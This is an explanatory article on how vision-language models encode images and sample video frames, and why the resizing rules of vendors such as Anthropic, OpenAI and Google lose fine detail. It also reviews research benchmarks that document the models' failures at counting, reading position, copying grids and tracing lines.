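# What vision-language models perceive in images and video: low-level features, semantic recognition and failures

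## How an image or a video becomes input to a model

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes text and images, and often video, as input and responds in text. Examples include Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 and open models such as Alibaba's Qwen, which researchers can download and examine. People use VLMs to read receipts, extract numbers from charts, describe photographs to blind users and operate computer programs from screenshots. VLMs name objects and scenes well but are far less reliable on questions that sound easier, such as how many stripes a shoe has, whether two lines touch or which way a ball rolled.

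Some of that weakness comes from how software prepares images and video for a VLM. The software shrinks an image if it is too large, then cuts it into small squares and turns the squares into lists of numbers. With video, it first discards most of the frames. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish enough of their rules for this step for readers to calculate much of what is lost.

### Low-level features and semantic recognition

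A low-level feature is a property that a person can describe without naming any object, such as colour, edge, texture, position, size or motion. Semantic recognition means assigning a named category or identity to what a picture shows, such as "bicycle" or "Mona Lisa". The AllSpark Team's *ResVision* (2026), a study of how VLMs handle small details, includes a photograph of 1152 by 750 pixels in which a shoe 63 pixels wide has four white stripes. Identifying the shoe is semantic recognition, while counting its stripes depends on low-level features, because a viewer has to find the edges between the light bars and the dark gaps.

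The VLM in the study counted three stripes in a photograph. When the team enlarged the whole photograph four times and asked again, it counted four, although enlarging a picture adds no information. This is a single photograph, and general knowledge may have biased the first answer toward three, since a famous sports brand puts three stripes on its shoes. But only the size changed, which suggests that the way the pixels entered the model affected the answer considerably.

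Reading needs both abilities at once. The letter E is a named category, but it differs from an F only by a short bar at the bottom.

### From pixels to visual tokens

A digital picture is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A language model takes a sequence of tokens, each a long list of numbers that stands for a word or part of a word. The front end of a VLM has to turn the grid into such a sequence.

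*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an introduction to the field, describes the usual method. The software divides the image into non-overlapping square patches of, for example, 16 by 16 pixels. It puts each patch's pixel values in one row and multiplies that row by a table of learned weights to get an initial list of numbers for the patch. A vision encoder then processes these lists. Most current vision encoders are transformers, like the language model, and their central operation is self-attention, which updates each patch's list with a weighted mixture of the other patches' lists. After a few dozen rounds, a patch's list reflects its surroundings as well as its own pixels.

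In the encoder of Qwen3.8, which *ResVision* describes in detail, a last stage joins each block of 2 by 2 patches into one visual token, so each token covers 32 by 32 pixels. The 3,072 colour values in that area become a list of 2,048 numbers. Token size varies by model. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (2026) gives 28 pixels per side for Qwen2.5-VL and 32 for Qwen3-VL, and notes that the software first resizes every picture to a whole number of tokens. At 32 pixels per side, the photograph of the shoe comes to about 36 by 23 tokens, and the shoe is two tokens wide.

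The language model receives these visual tokens row by row, in the same sequence as the words. In the open model that *Molmo2* (2026) describes, the sequence also includes a marker where an image starts, a number for each image if there are several, and extra tokens that convey whether the picture is wide or tall. In the standard design, which *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025) sets out, the encoder processes the picture while a separate part of the model turns the question into tokens. The encoder therefore compresses the photograph in the same way whether the user asks about the number of stripes or the weather.

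Older designs resize every picture to one fixed size, and many published tests used them. LLaVA-1.5, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), pads each picture to a square and resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels, which always gives 576 tokens. InternVL3.5 converts each square of 448 by 448 pixels into 256 tokens. For larger pictures, such models can cut the image into several tiles of that size and encode them separately. Patches in different tiles then cannot exchange information during encoding, so an object that crosses a tile border reaches the language model as separately encoded parts.

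To measure how much fine pattern survives the encoder, the AllSpark Team trained a linear decoder to rebuild each 32-by-32-pixel region from its token, and compared its accuracy on coarse and fine patterns. From the output of the first stage, the decoder could rebuild patterns almost as fine as the pixel grid allows. From the final token, it recovered less than half of the variation in patterns that repeated more than 0.77 times per token, meaning a period shorter than about 42 pixels. The stripes on the shoe repeated about twice per token at the original size and about once every two tokens in the enlarged copy, so enlarging the image brought them within this limit. In a second test, the team fed the encoder a fine grating and a copy with the light and dark bars swapped. On a scale where 0 means identical and 2 means opposite, the encoder's representations of the two were 1.42 apart after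 the first stage and 0.07 apart at the end.

These figures come from only one family of encoders, and a linear decoder can miss information that a token holds in a more complex form. VLMs can also read ordinary print, whose strokes repeat many times within 42 pixels, so some information about fine patterns must reach the model. Plausibly, the encoder keeps what a pattern means, such as the word it spells, and drops much of how it looks. That would fit the purpose *From Pixels to Prompts* gives for encoders, which is to turn pixels into semantic features, and it would make a stripe count harder to recover than a brand name.

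Where a detail falls on the grid matters too. When the AllSpark Team moved an otherwise unchanged 14-pixel pattern from the middle of one token to the border with the next, the similarity of the final token to its original value fell from 1.00 to 0.68.

### Models without a vision encoder

Some recent models have no vision encoder. One is the unified 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, Google's family of open models (a parameter is one learned weight). The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists encoders of 150 or 550 million parameters for the other Gemma 4 models. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) starts from the unified version, which groups 16-pixel patches three by three, so that one token covers 48 by 48 pixels. This version sends the raw pixel values through little more than one linear layer, adds numbers that mark the row and column, and passes the result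 to the language model, which does the rest of the visual processing.

Leaving out the pretrained encoder makes a model simpler, but the model then gets less from the picture, at least at the scales that researchers have tried in public. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) measured how much a picture helps a model predict the accompanying text by comparing predictions given the real picture, the same picture with its patches shuffled, and a uniform blank. On pictures of text, after 40 billion training tokens, having the patches in the correct order improved prediction by 0.70 nats (1 nat is about 1.4 bits) for a model with a pretrained encoder and by 0.06 nats for a model without one. When the model had to read digits off a document, the picture raised accuracy by 27.5 points with the encoder and by 1.7 to 3.4 points without it.

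Researchers disagree about where the encoder's advantage comes from. In the same study, an encoder that started from random weights extracted no more from the images than the plain linear layer did over a run of 8 billion tokens, which suggests that the benefit comes from the encoder's earlier training on images. But in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), an encoder also trained from scratch beat the encoder-free recipe on visual understanding, even when the encoder-free model was given 0.4 billion extra parameters to match the encoder's size. The two studies used different recipes and amounts of training, and either difference could explain the conflict.

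Public documentation doesn't settle which networks the frontier models, the most capable models available at a given time, use to process images. Anthropic's and OpenAI's guides give patch sizes but don't describe the network that processes the patches, and *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026), a study of document reading, notes that Google has not disclosed Gemini's architecture. The vendors do publish their rules for resizing.

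### The resizing rules for Claude, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini

For Claude, Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, sets one visual token per patch of 28 by 28 pixels. The cost of a picture follows from its size, where the brackets mean rounding up:

tokens = ⌈width / 28⌉ × ⌈height / 28⌉

Every model limits an image's longest side and its number of tokens. The limits are 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens on the standard tier, and 2,576 pixels and 4,784 tokens on the high-resolution tier, which covers Claude 4.7 and all later models, including Claude Fable 5.2. A study that used an earlier Claude model therefore tested it on coarser versions of large images than current models would receive.

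Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* describes how the software finds the largest size that keeps the picture's proportions and meets the limits on side length and token count, then pads the right and bottom edges with empty pixels up to a multiple of 28. For most photographs and screenshots, the token limit determines the size. An A4 page scanned at 1075 by 1520 pixels has both sides under the 1,568-pixel limit, but it would need 39 × 55 = 2,145 tokens, which is over the token limit. On the standard tier, Claude shrinks it to 924 by 1307 pixels and pads it to 924 by 1316, which uses 1,551 tokens.

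GPT-6 Astra uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and OpenAI lets the developer choose a level of detail for each picture. At "low", the picture has to fit within 512 by 512 pixels. At "high", it may take up to 2,500 patches. At "original", it keeps its dimensions unless a side exceeds 65,535 pixels. A picture that still needs more than 30,000 patches after these steps produces an error. The default setting, "auto", behaves like "original" for this model. OpenAI charges 1.2 tokens per patch.

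Earlier OpenAI models, which appear in many tests from 2025, had stricter size limits. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 fit an image within 2,048 × 2,048 pixels, reduce its shorter side to 768 pixels and then count the 512 × 512 tiles needed to cover it. A large screenshot therefore loses most of its pixels, even at the "high" setting.

Google's *Media resolution* gives a budget of tokens per picture instead of a patch size in pixels. For Gemini 3 and Gemini 4, the default is about 1,120 tokens, which developers can lower to 560 or 280 or raise to 2,240. A passport photograph and a scanned poster have the same default budget, so each token covers much more of the poster. The related open model Gemma 4 shows how such a budget can work. Its report gives ceilings of 70, 140, 280, 560 and 1,120 tokens, while *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* lists 64, 121, 256, 529 and 1,089 for the same model. These lower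 numbers are the sizes of the largest square grids that fit under each ceiling, from 8 by 8 to 33 by 33.

### One screenshot under each set of rules

A screenshot from a 4K monitor is 3840 by 2160 pixels. At full size it would need 138 × 78 = 10,764 of Claude's tokens, which is over the limit on both the standard and high-resolution tiers. The standard tier reduces it to 1456 by 819 pixels, or 1,560 tokens, which shrinks letters 12 pixels high to about 4.5 pixels. The high-resolution tier reduces it to 2576 by 1449 pixels, or 4,784 tokens, which shrinks the same letters to about 8 pixels.

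A capital E has three bars with two gaps between them, so it needs at least five rows of pixels to show them all. A letter 8 pixels tall has room for every bar, but at 4.5 pixels the bars and gaps blur into grey. A common word may still be guessable from its outline, but the outline doesn't help with a part number or a password.

At the "original" setting, GPT-6 Astra leaves the screenshot unchanged and covers it with 120 × 68 = 8,160 patches. OpenAI bills this as 9,792 tokens, which comes to about 10 cents at the input price of $10 per million tokens listed on its reference page, *GPT-6 Astra*. At "high", the formula gives an image of about 2104 by 1184 pixels, with letters 6.6 pixels high. Google's guide gives no pixel size for Gemini, so the letter height cannot be calculated. For every setting, though, one can calculate how large a square of the original screenshot each token represents,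 assuming Gemini spreads its token budget evenly.

| Model and setting | Working size (pixels) | Tokens or patches | Height of a 12-pixel letter | Original square per token (side, pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, standard tier | 1456 × 819 | 1,560 | 4.5 | 74 |
| Claude, high-resolution tier | 2576 × 1449 | 4,784 | 8 | 42 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 512 × 288 | 144 | 1.6 | 240 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | about 2104 × 1184 | about 2,440 | 6.6 | 58 |
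| GPT-6 Astra, original | 3840 × 2160 | 8,160 | 12 | 32 |
| Gemini 4, default | not stated | about 1,120 | not stated | about 86 |
| Gemini 4, ultra-high | not stated | about 2,240 | not stated | about 61 |

The last column shows how much of the screen each token has to represent. If the lines of text on the screen are 20 pixels apart, one token on Claude's standard tier has to represent parts of three or four lines. The column does not rank the models, because a token from one vendor may hold more information than a token from another, and nobody outside the companies can compare them directly.

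A sharper original does not always help. On the standard tier, 1920-by-1080 and 4K screenshots of the same screen are both reduced to 1456 by 819 pixels, so the 4K version has no advantage. Cropping the image to the relevant part before sending it can help, because the crop may then fit without any reduction. The accuracy a model gains from higher resolution varies with the task and has to be measured by experiment.

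### Video as a series of still pictures

VLMs that accept video treat it as a series of still frames, and frame sampling is the choice of which frames the model receives. According to Google's *Video understanding*, Gemini by default samples one frame per second and adds a timestamp for every second. Each frame gets about 70 tokens, a sixteenth of the number for a single image, though developers can raise this to 280. For a full-HD frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels, 70 tokens form a grid of roughly 11 by 6, so each token covers a square about 170 pixels wide.

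Using so few tokens makes room for long videos. At 70 tokens per frame and 25 tokens per second of sound, a video takes 95 tokens a second, so three hours come to about a million tokens. That is about the limit for a Gemini model with a one-million-token context window (the amount of input a model can take at once), and Google gives three hours as the maximum.

By default, Gemini samples video at one frame per second, so it receives about 10 of the 240 frames in a 10-second clip filmed at 24 frames per second. If an event in the clip lasts 0.3 seconds, like a blink or a ball hitting a bat, there is a 30% chance that a sampled frame captures it and a 70% chance that it is missing from the model's input. In general, the chance of capturing an event equals its length times the sampling rate, up to a maximum of 100%.

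A single frame from a 0.3-second event shows only that something happened. To tell which way the ball moved, a model normally needs two frames from the event, which it never gets at one frame per second. Google allows custom rates and uses five frames per second in one of its code examples. At that rate, frames are 0.2 seconds apart, so at least one always falls within the event, and two do half of the time. Sampling can also hide repetition, since a lamp that blinks exactly once a second looks permanently on or permanently off to a model that samples once a second.

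Open models handle the sequence of frames in much the same way. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Keye-VL-2.0, an open model from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, encodes each sampled frame as a separate picture and puts a written timestamp before its tokens. *Molmo2* describes a similar mixture of frames and timestamps that always includes the video's last frame, because most video players leave that frame on the screen. No token in such a design represents motion itself, so the language model has to infer it from differences between still frames.

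Gemini 4 Argon and several of Google's smaller Flash models also have a mode that loads parts of the video on demand, so the sampling can change from question to question.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude accept still images but not video. OpenAI's page for GPT-6 Astra marks video as "Not supported", and Anthropic's *Models overview* lists text and images as the inputs for all its current models. If a user sends Claude an animated GIF, the model receives only the first frame. Anyone who wants to test these models on video has to extract the frames and send them as images, up to 600 per request for most Claude models and 1,500 for OpenAI's. The context window can lower that limit. A full-HD frame takes up 2,691 tokens on Claude's high-resolution tier, so about 370 frames, or 15 seconds of film at 24 frames per second, fill a million-token window. Testers therefore send only some of the frames, each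 choosing them by their own rule, so a "video" score for Claude or GPT-6 Astra depends on both that rule and the model.

### Fine detail and fast motion

Later processing cannot restore detail removed by resizing or frame sampling unless the model can return to the original file. If resizing leaves the letters in a screenshot 4.5 pixels high, more reasoning won't enlarge them, but cropping a closer view from the original can. Likewise, the model will miss a blink that falls between two sampled frames unless it can take more frames from the original video.

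Resizing images and sampling video frames remove small or brief details more than the information needed to recognise objects and scenes. A 512-pixel thumbnail of a screenshot is usually enough to recognise a spreadsheet with a chart next to it, but it may not show whether a digit in the third column is a 3 or an 8. Ten frames are usually enough to recognise a kitchen and a person cooking, but they may not show whether the cook dropped the egg or put it down. These losses alone would make a model look good at naming things and poor at measuring them, even if it perceived the remaining input perfectly.

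Downscaling cannot account for every error. A drawing of 1000 by 1000 pixels passes through both of Claude's tiers and GPT-6 Astra's default setting without any reduction. If it shows two thick lines that cross in the middle, the crossing is clearly visible in the pixels the model receives, so a wrong answer about the drawing has to come from the encoder or the language model.

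## Tests on drawn shapes, grids and colour patterns

Many research groups test VLMs on simple pictures drawn by a short program, such as two crossing lines. The program records the correct answer as it places the circles, lines or coloured cells, which rules out labelling mistakes. Researchers can change one property, such as the gap between two circles, and keep everything else the same. A new drawing is also unlikely to be in a model's training data, whereas a model may remember a famous photograph or a popular exam question along with its answer. Simple drawings also give a model little context to guess from, since a plain white background gives no clue about whether two circles overlap, while a kitchen in a photograph makes a kettle likely.

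### BlindTest and the effect of crowding

Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, based their seven-task test, BlindTest, on the idea of the optometrist's eye chart. In two tasks, the model judges whether two circles overlap and names the letter inside a red oval. In the other five, it counts the crossings between a red and a blue line, overlapping shapes laid out like the Olympic rings, nested squares, the rows and columns of a grid, and the single-colour routes between two stations on a toy subway map. The team expected people to score 100%.

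Four leading 2024 models averaged 58.07% accuracy, compared with 24% for random guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 77.84%. The table gives accuracy in percent for each task, with the overlapping shapes split into circles and pentagons. It also includes Gemini 2.0 Flash, a later model that the team added in a March 2025 revision.

| Task | Guessing | Average of the four 2024 models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
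|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line crossings | 33.3 | 56.8 | 75.4 | 85.4 |
| Two circles | 50.0 | 86.7 | 90.8 | 81.0 |
| Circled letter | 5.8 | 79.4 | 87.9 | 81.7 |
| Overlapping circles | 20.0 | 39.4 | 66.5 | 55.6 |
| Overlapping pentagons | 20.0 | 31.0 | 77.7 | 44.2 |
| Nested squares | 25.0 | 75.0 | 92.1 | 96.3 |
| Rows and columns | 4.6 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 66.9 |
| Subway routes | 33.3 | 48.9 | 58.2 | 71.0 |
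| All tasks | 24.0 | 58.1 | 77.8 | 72.8 |

When two circles overlapped, GPT-4o was right at least 97% of the time. When a gap of 5% of the diameter separated them, it was right 18% of the time, and it needed a gap of nearly half a diameter to get back above 95%. In the letter task, the models often named the letter next to the circled one. Tripling the width of the drawings made little difference to accuracy on the line and circle tasks, so a shortage of pixels can't explain the mistakes on those tasks.

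Memory also affected the models' answers. All four models counted five overlapping circles correctly at least 83% of the time, but the accuracy of three of them dropped sharply at six. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted a picture with more than five circles, it answered "five" 99.74% of the time. Five overlapping circles in two rows form the Olympic logo. The models answered "five" much less often with pentagons, which have no such famous arrangement.

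To separate the effect of crowding from that of odd pictures and questions, the team redrew the images with more space and kept the questions the same. With the circles fully apart, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's counting accuracy rose from 66% to 100% and Claude 3 Sonnet's from 30% to 96%. Extra space between letters raised Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy on the circled-letter task from 72% to 92%. But GPT-4o reached only 66% on separated circles, and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached only 51% because it tended to answer five.

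The team then tested two small open models, LLaVA-OneVision with 0.5 billion parameters and Phi-3.5-vision with 4.2 billion. They averaged the vision encoder's output over all the patches of a picture and trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the answer from that average. The probes judged new pictures of circles and line pairs with at least 99.47% accuracy. The complete models scored 73% and 84% on the circles, and 33% and 38% on the line crossings, where guessing gives 33%. So the encoder's output contained the answer, but the language models did not reliably use it. The probes, unlike the language models, were trained on thousands of labelled examples of the exact question, so the gap is weaker evidence against the language models than it first appears. A larger language model helps. LLaVA-OneVision's 72-billion-parameter version uses the same encoder as the smallest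 one, yet it found the circled letter 46% of the time, against less than 20% for the smallest.

Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 72.75% on BlindTest, beating three of the four original models but not Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test's pictures have been online since 2024 and newer models may have trained on them, so a high score today would be hard to interpret unless the tester drew new ones.

### Copying out a whole grid

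*Grid2Matrix* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can transcribe a whole picture, whereas a BlindTest answer is a single number or letter. The model receives a square grid of coloured cells and a key, such as white = 0, red = 1 and blue = 2, and has to write out the grid as rows of numbers. The picture is always 512 by 512 pixels, so finer grids have smaller cells. For grids with three colours, the table gives the share of grids the model copied without a mistake and the share of individual cells it got right.

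| Grid | GPT-5-mini: whole grids / cells (%) | Gemini 3 Flash: whole grids / cells (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 97.3 / 99.9 | 99.0 / 100 |
| 9 × 9 | 0 / 65.6 | 97.3 / 100 |
| 12 × 12 | 0 / 41.5 | 69.7 / 99.2 |
| 20 × 20 | 0 / 33.7 | 0 / 87.8 |
| 32 × 32 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 38.5 |

Zhang and colleagues describe a sharp collapse as grids get larger. This is true of GPT-5-mini, whose accuracy per cell fell from 99.9% to 65.6% between one grid size and the next. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy per cell declined more gradually, to 87.8% on 20 × 20 grids. Its collapse is partly a result of counting only perfect copies. A 20 × 20 grid has 400 cells, so if errors were random, a model would need to get 99.8% of cells right to copy even half of these grids perfectly.

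A lack of resolution doesn't explain the failures on the coarser grids. In a 9 × 9 grid each cell is 57 pixels wide, larger than the patches of any model described above. The encoders also retain enough detail to identify the cells, even on finer grids. A small network trained to read the grid from the encoder output of two open models, InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B, recovered every cell of a 32 × 32 grid for both. Yet the complete Qwen model got 35% of cells right on a 12 × 12 grid, where guessing among three colours gives 33%.

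Some of the errors may come from writing out the answer rather than from seeing the picture. On the larger grids, GPT-5-mini stayed fairly accurate in the top-left corner and failed elsewhere, and the open models mostly became less accurate towards the right and bottom. This would be expected if the models lost track of their position while writing out a long list. Gemini's errors at 12 × 12 were also clustered, with most of them in a minority of grids. It copied 99.2% of cells correctly. Randomly scattered errors at that rate would leave about 31% of grids perfect, but it copied 70% perfectly.

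At very fine grids, the encoder does limit performance. The probes did better on cells inside a single patch than on cells split by a patch border. This agrees with the AllSpark Team's finding that moving a small pattern onto a token border changes its representation.

### Correct answers from misread pictures

A correct answer does not prove that a model read the picture correctly. In *Do You See Me*, Kanade and Ganu (2026) took 150 IQ-style puzzles from two existing question sets and checked Claude 3.5 Sonnet's written reasoning by hand. In 29.0% of its correct answers, the reasoning contained a mistake about what the picture showed, and only 54.8% of the correct answers had no errors of any kind. The paper's first version gives the model's score on these puzzles as 41%, or about 62 correct answers, so the 29.0% represents about 18 cases. Written reasoning is also an imperfect record of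 how a model reaches its answer.

The main part of the same study asks 2,612 questions about drawn images. They cover seven skills that psychologists test in people, including counting shapes of a given colour, recognising a letter made of blocks, finding a figure against a noisy background and choosing the piece that completes a broken outline. Five of the skills are tested with both flat drawings and realistically rendered scenes. Fifteen people averaged 95.83%. The best of eleven models overall, Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged 56.0% on the flat drawings and 53.1% on the rendered scenes.

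Kanade and Ganu set the range of difficulty by making the pictures harder until GPT-4o began to fail often, so the size of the gap between models and people partly depends on that choice. The differences between skills are more informative. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 88% on counting shapes by colour but 8% on finding a figure against a noisy background, while people scored 98% or more on both. In a separate experiment, accuracy dropped markedly when the researchers shrank objects to about the size of one patch (14 pixels).

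The researchers also turned an open question about counting shapes into a multiple-choice one, and GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 23.2% to 41.8%. They conclude that the model was exploiting cues in the options, but random guessing would produce almost the same score. If there were four options, a model that knew the answer 23.2% of the time and guessed otherwise would score 23.2 + 76.8 / 4 = 42.4%. Under either explanation, the multiple-choice score overstates what the model perceived, and many popular image tests use this format.

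### Characters in dots and damaged photographs

Doctors check for colour blindness with Ishihara plates, in which dots of one colour form a number among dots of another. In *HueManity*, Grover, Tamarapalli and colleagues (2025) generated 83,850 such pictures, each hiding two characters. To read a character, a viewer has to group many separate dots by colour, despite random variation in their shade. Size is not the obstacle, because the characters are hundreds of pixels tall and the dots are between 8 and 30 pixels across.

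As a control, the team showed the models the same characters in solid white on black. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several others read every two-digit number. On the dotted versions, GPT-4.1 scored highest, at 33.6%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.4%, while random guessing would score 1.1%. With letters mixed in, GPT-4.1 dropped to 3.0%, although it also read only 80% of the solid versions of these characters. Sixteen people with normal colour vision scored 99.4% on the numbers and 93.3% on the mixed characters, where their errors came from pairs such as "s" and "S".

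ResNet-50, an older image classifier, reached 96.5% and 94.5% after training on 2,000 of the pictures. Grover and colleagues take this as a sign that the VLMs' weakness lies in their architecture or training. The result does show that the pictures contain enough information for a modest network to learn the task. But ResNet-50 had been trained on this exact kind of picture and the VLMs had not, so we can't tell from the comparison whether architecture or training is to blame. Giving the VLMs a few solved examples in the prompt did not help much. GPT-4.1 mini fell from 19% with no examples to 6% with five.

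The gap between models and people almost disappears when the task is to identify how a photograph has been distorted. *DistortBench* (Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar, 2026) uses software to distort 100 clean photographs in 27 ways, including blur, noise, compression, colour shifts and rotation, at five strengths each. The model sees only the distorted photograph and picks one of four options, each naming a type of distortion and a strength. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters did best, at 61.9%, and GPT-5.4 scored 51.6%. Three people with imaging experience averaged 60.2% on a sample of 256 photographs, and their majority vote was right 65.7% of the time.

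The best model was therefore about as good as one trained person. The majority vote of the three people scored higher, but the gap is not statistically secure, because the uncertainty range for the human score is 59.4% to 71.5% and that score excludes the 9% of photographs on which all three disagreed. People and models mostly erred in judging how severe the damage was, which depends on a scale that neither had learned. On some types of damage, however, people did far better. They recognised every rotation and every Gaussian blur, whereas some models recognised fewer than 40% of the rotations. On the smearing left by noise-removal software, people scored 83% and the 18 models averaged 26%, which is about chance level.

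GPT-5.4 was right on 38.4% of the faintest distortions and 72.9% of the strongest, so its middling average understates its performance on obvious damage. Qwen3.5 did best on the strongest distortions (73.0%) and second best on the faintest (64.7%). The researchers created the damage artificially and tested only one proprietary model, so the results may not apply to photographs taken with a dirty lens or to other companies' models.

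### Left and right

Vision-language models can have trouble even with position, which most people would expect to be easy. For *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition* (2025), Khemlani, Tran and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory rendered 64 everyday objects in pairs on a table, such as a blender to the right of a cupcake. The resulting set of 4,032 pictures is called TableTest. They chose three open models that could name the single objects at least 96% of the time, then asked each about left and right in eight ways.

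Accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the question. Llama 3.2 (11 billion parameters) was correct 98% of the time when asked whether the blender was to the left or right of the cupcake, but only 26% of the time when asked to fill in both blanks in "The … is to the left of the …". When asked to choose a statement that was *not* true of the picture, with two of the four options correct, all three models scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

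Negation is clearly hard for these models, but Llama scored 96% on the two-blank question when it was given a written description instead of the picture, for instance that the blender was on the right side of the table and the cupcake on the left. The model could understand the sentence, reason about left and right, and name the objects, but it could not reliably combine these abilities when the positions had to come from an image.

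These were small open models from 2024 or earlier, and there is less recent evidence. *LRR-Bench* (Kong, Duan and colleagues, 2025) also used only generated pictures, with questions on position, movement and rotation. People were nearly perfect on every task. The VLMs matched them only on the two simplest, and even the best VLMs scored close to zero on several others. In *SpatialChain* (2026), a benchmark of spatial reasoning, Claude 4.6 correctly answered 76% of "left of" questions and 83% of "right of" questions, with more than 300 of each, and 93% of "in front of" questions. It may have done better on "in front of" because knowing which objects usually go together helps there, whereas left and right can be determined only from the picture. The benchmark's test questions are weighted towards complex scenes, so these scores can't be compared directly with those for two objects on a table.

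### Searching, comparing and tracing

Berman and Deng (2025) noted in *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* that newer models were scoring higher on tests like BlindTest, and argued that most questions in such tests need only a single look. They wrote three tasks that require linking evidence from distant parts of a picture, and ran them on models from spring 2025 with reasoning at its highest setting. One of the researchers also took the main versions of the tasks and scored at least 99.5% on each.

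The comparison task shows the model an object made of two to six simple shapes and asks whether the same object appears in a second picture, where it may have been moved, rotated or scaled as a whole. No model did significantly better than chance. In a variant where the object was not moved, rotated or scaled, so that any difference was visible in the pixels, OpenAI's o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 12 to 17 points higher but were still more than 25 points below the human score.

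In the search test, each shape in a grid carries a label naming another shape, such as "red square". The model follows the labels for two to four steps and reports the colour of the last shape. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini did clearly better than the 9% expected from guessing, but most of the other models did not. About 30% of the labels name a shape that isn't on the grid, so a model that reaches one could tell that it had made a mistake earlier. Berman and Deng found no sign that any model used this clue.

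Tracing wires was the hardest task. The model sees a circuit board and has to name the component at the other end of a given wire. If each wire has its own colour, matching the colour at both ends is enough, and the models did best on that version. If all the wires are the same colour, the model has to follow the line. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on that version, at 27%, where guessing would score about 14%. The three strongest models were less accurate when wires were longer or had more crossings, as expected if they were tracing badly, but the scores are too low to rule out that they were using rough cues such as nearness.

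A year later, models had become much better at searching, at least in simple displays. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) used methods from the psychology of attention. In one experiment, the model looks for a red T among red Ls and black Ts, so it has to use both colour and shape to identify the target. With 32 letters on the screen, GPT-4o was right 50% of the time and o4-mini 54%, no better than chance, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were right 98% of the time. Because all four models were given the same test, these results are clearer evidence of progress than scores from different papers.

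Wick then blurred the displays by shrinking each picture and enlarging it again, until the letters were smears a few pixels across. Both newer models still found the target at every level of blur. Reading text at that size would be harder, because the models only had to tell a T from an L, not tell twenty-six letters apart. They kept nearly all of their accuracy when the Ts and Ls were all black and colour gave no help. When asked to count one to four Ts among up to 32 letters, Claude was exactly right in 96.7% of 300 displays and GPT-5.5 in 99.3%. People tend to undercount in such displays because finding one target makes them more likely to miss the next, but the models did not show this tendency.

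The one clear failure was on the simplest displays, rows of vertical bars. Asked whether any bar was tilted, Claude Opus 4.8 answered correctly in 51 of 100 displays with no tilted bar and reported a tilted bar in the other 49. When it had to check rows of tilted bars for a vertical one, it was right in 96 of 100 displays that had none. GPT-5.5 made no errors in either version. People find the first version easy because a tilted bar stands out at a glance. Wick notes that the question was worded differently in the two versions, which might account for part of the difference. With 25 trials for each combination of conditions, the study can detect large effects like this one but not small ones.

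### When longer reasoning helps

GPT-5.5 generally reasoned more than Claude before answering. It typically produced 241 tokens of reasoning when none of the bars was tilted, compared with 69 when one was, and more than a thousand per display on the most crowded counting tasks. Claude decided how much to reason and did almost none on most of these pictures. Wick also ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model, with and without reasoning, and reasoning raised its accuracy on the 32-letter search from 90% to 98%.

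In other tests, reasoning made little difference or lowered accuracy. On BlindTest, the version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that reasons at length scored 71.59%, slightly below the standard version. Goyal and colleagues compared five open models with and without reasoning on the damaged photographs, and reasoning lowered accuracy in four of the five models by 2 to 8 points.

Kanade and Ganu offer an explanation that fits most of these results. Reasoning takes place in words, so it should help when words can capture what matters in the picture and hurt when they can't. Their own models did better with step-by-step answers on questions about positions in a grid, but often did worse when judging whether two slightly different shapes were the same. Reasoning can break a search through 32 letters into small yes-or-no checks, but it can't do this for judging how blurred a photograph is. Tracing wires of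 the same colour is also hard to do in words, because it is difficult to describe a line's path accurately enough to follow it.

### How far drawn images resemble real ones

People rarely ask a chatbot whether two circles touch. A VLM learns mostly from photographs, documents and web pages, so it might fail on a drawing only because the drawing is unfamiliar, and do well on the pictures people actually use. Some test results support this view. In BlindTest, putting one word in each cell of a grid roughly doubled the models' accuracy at counting its rows and columns, and real tables nearly always contain text. In Do You See Me, GPT-4o counted shapes correctly in 23% of the flat drawings and 81% of the realistic scenes, although the two sets were not matched for difficulty. The models that averaged 58% on BlindTest scored around 90% or higher on standard questions about charts and documents.

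The spacing experiments are the best evidence that the Claude models' errors on overlapping circles didn't come mainly from the shapes looking artificial. The models counted separate circles almost perfectly, though these are just as artificial as overlapping ones. Realistic rendering did not always help. On letters built from blocks, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 32% in flat drawings to 18% in rendered scenes, where people scored 99.6%. High scores on chart tests don't show that a model can see where lines cross, because many charts print their values as text, which the model can read instead.

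Researchers also argue that the drawn tasks involve the same steps as practical ones. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues mention subway maps and sheet music, Zhang and colleagues mention tables, forms and screens, and Berman and Deng mention wiring diagrams. The wiring diagram is the most convincing example because the test picture closely resembles one. Grover and colleagues suggest that a model that can't find a number among dots may also misread a faded receipt, but they tested no receipts, and a receipt has words, prices and totals that can be checked against each other.

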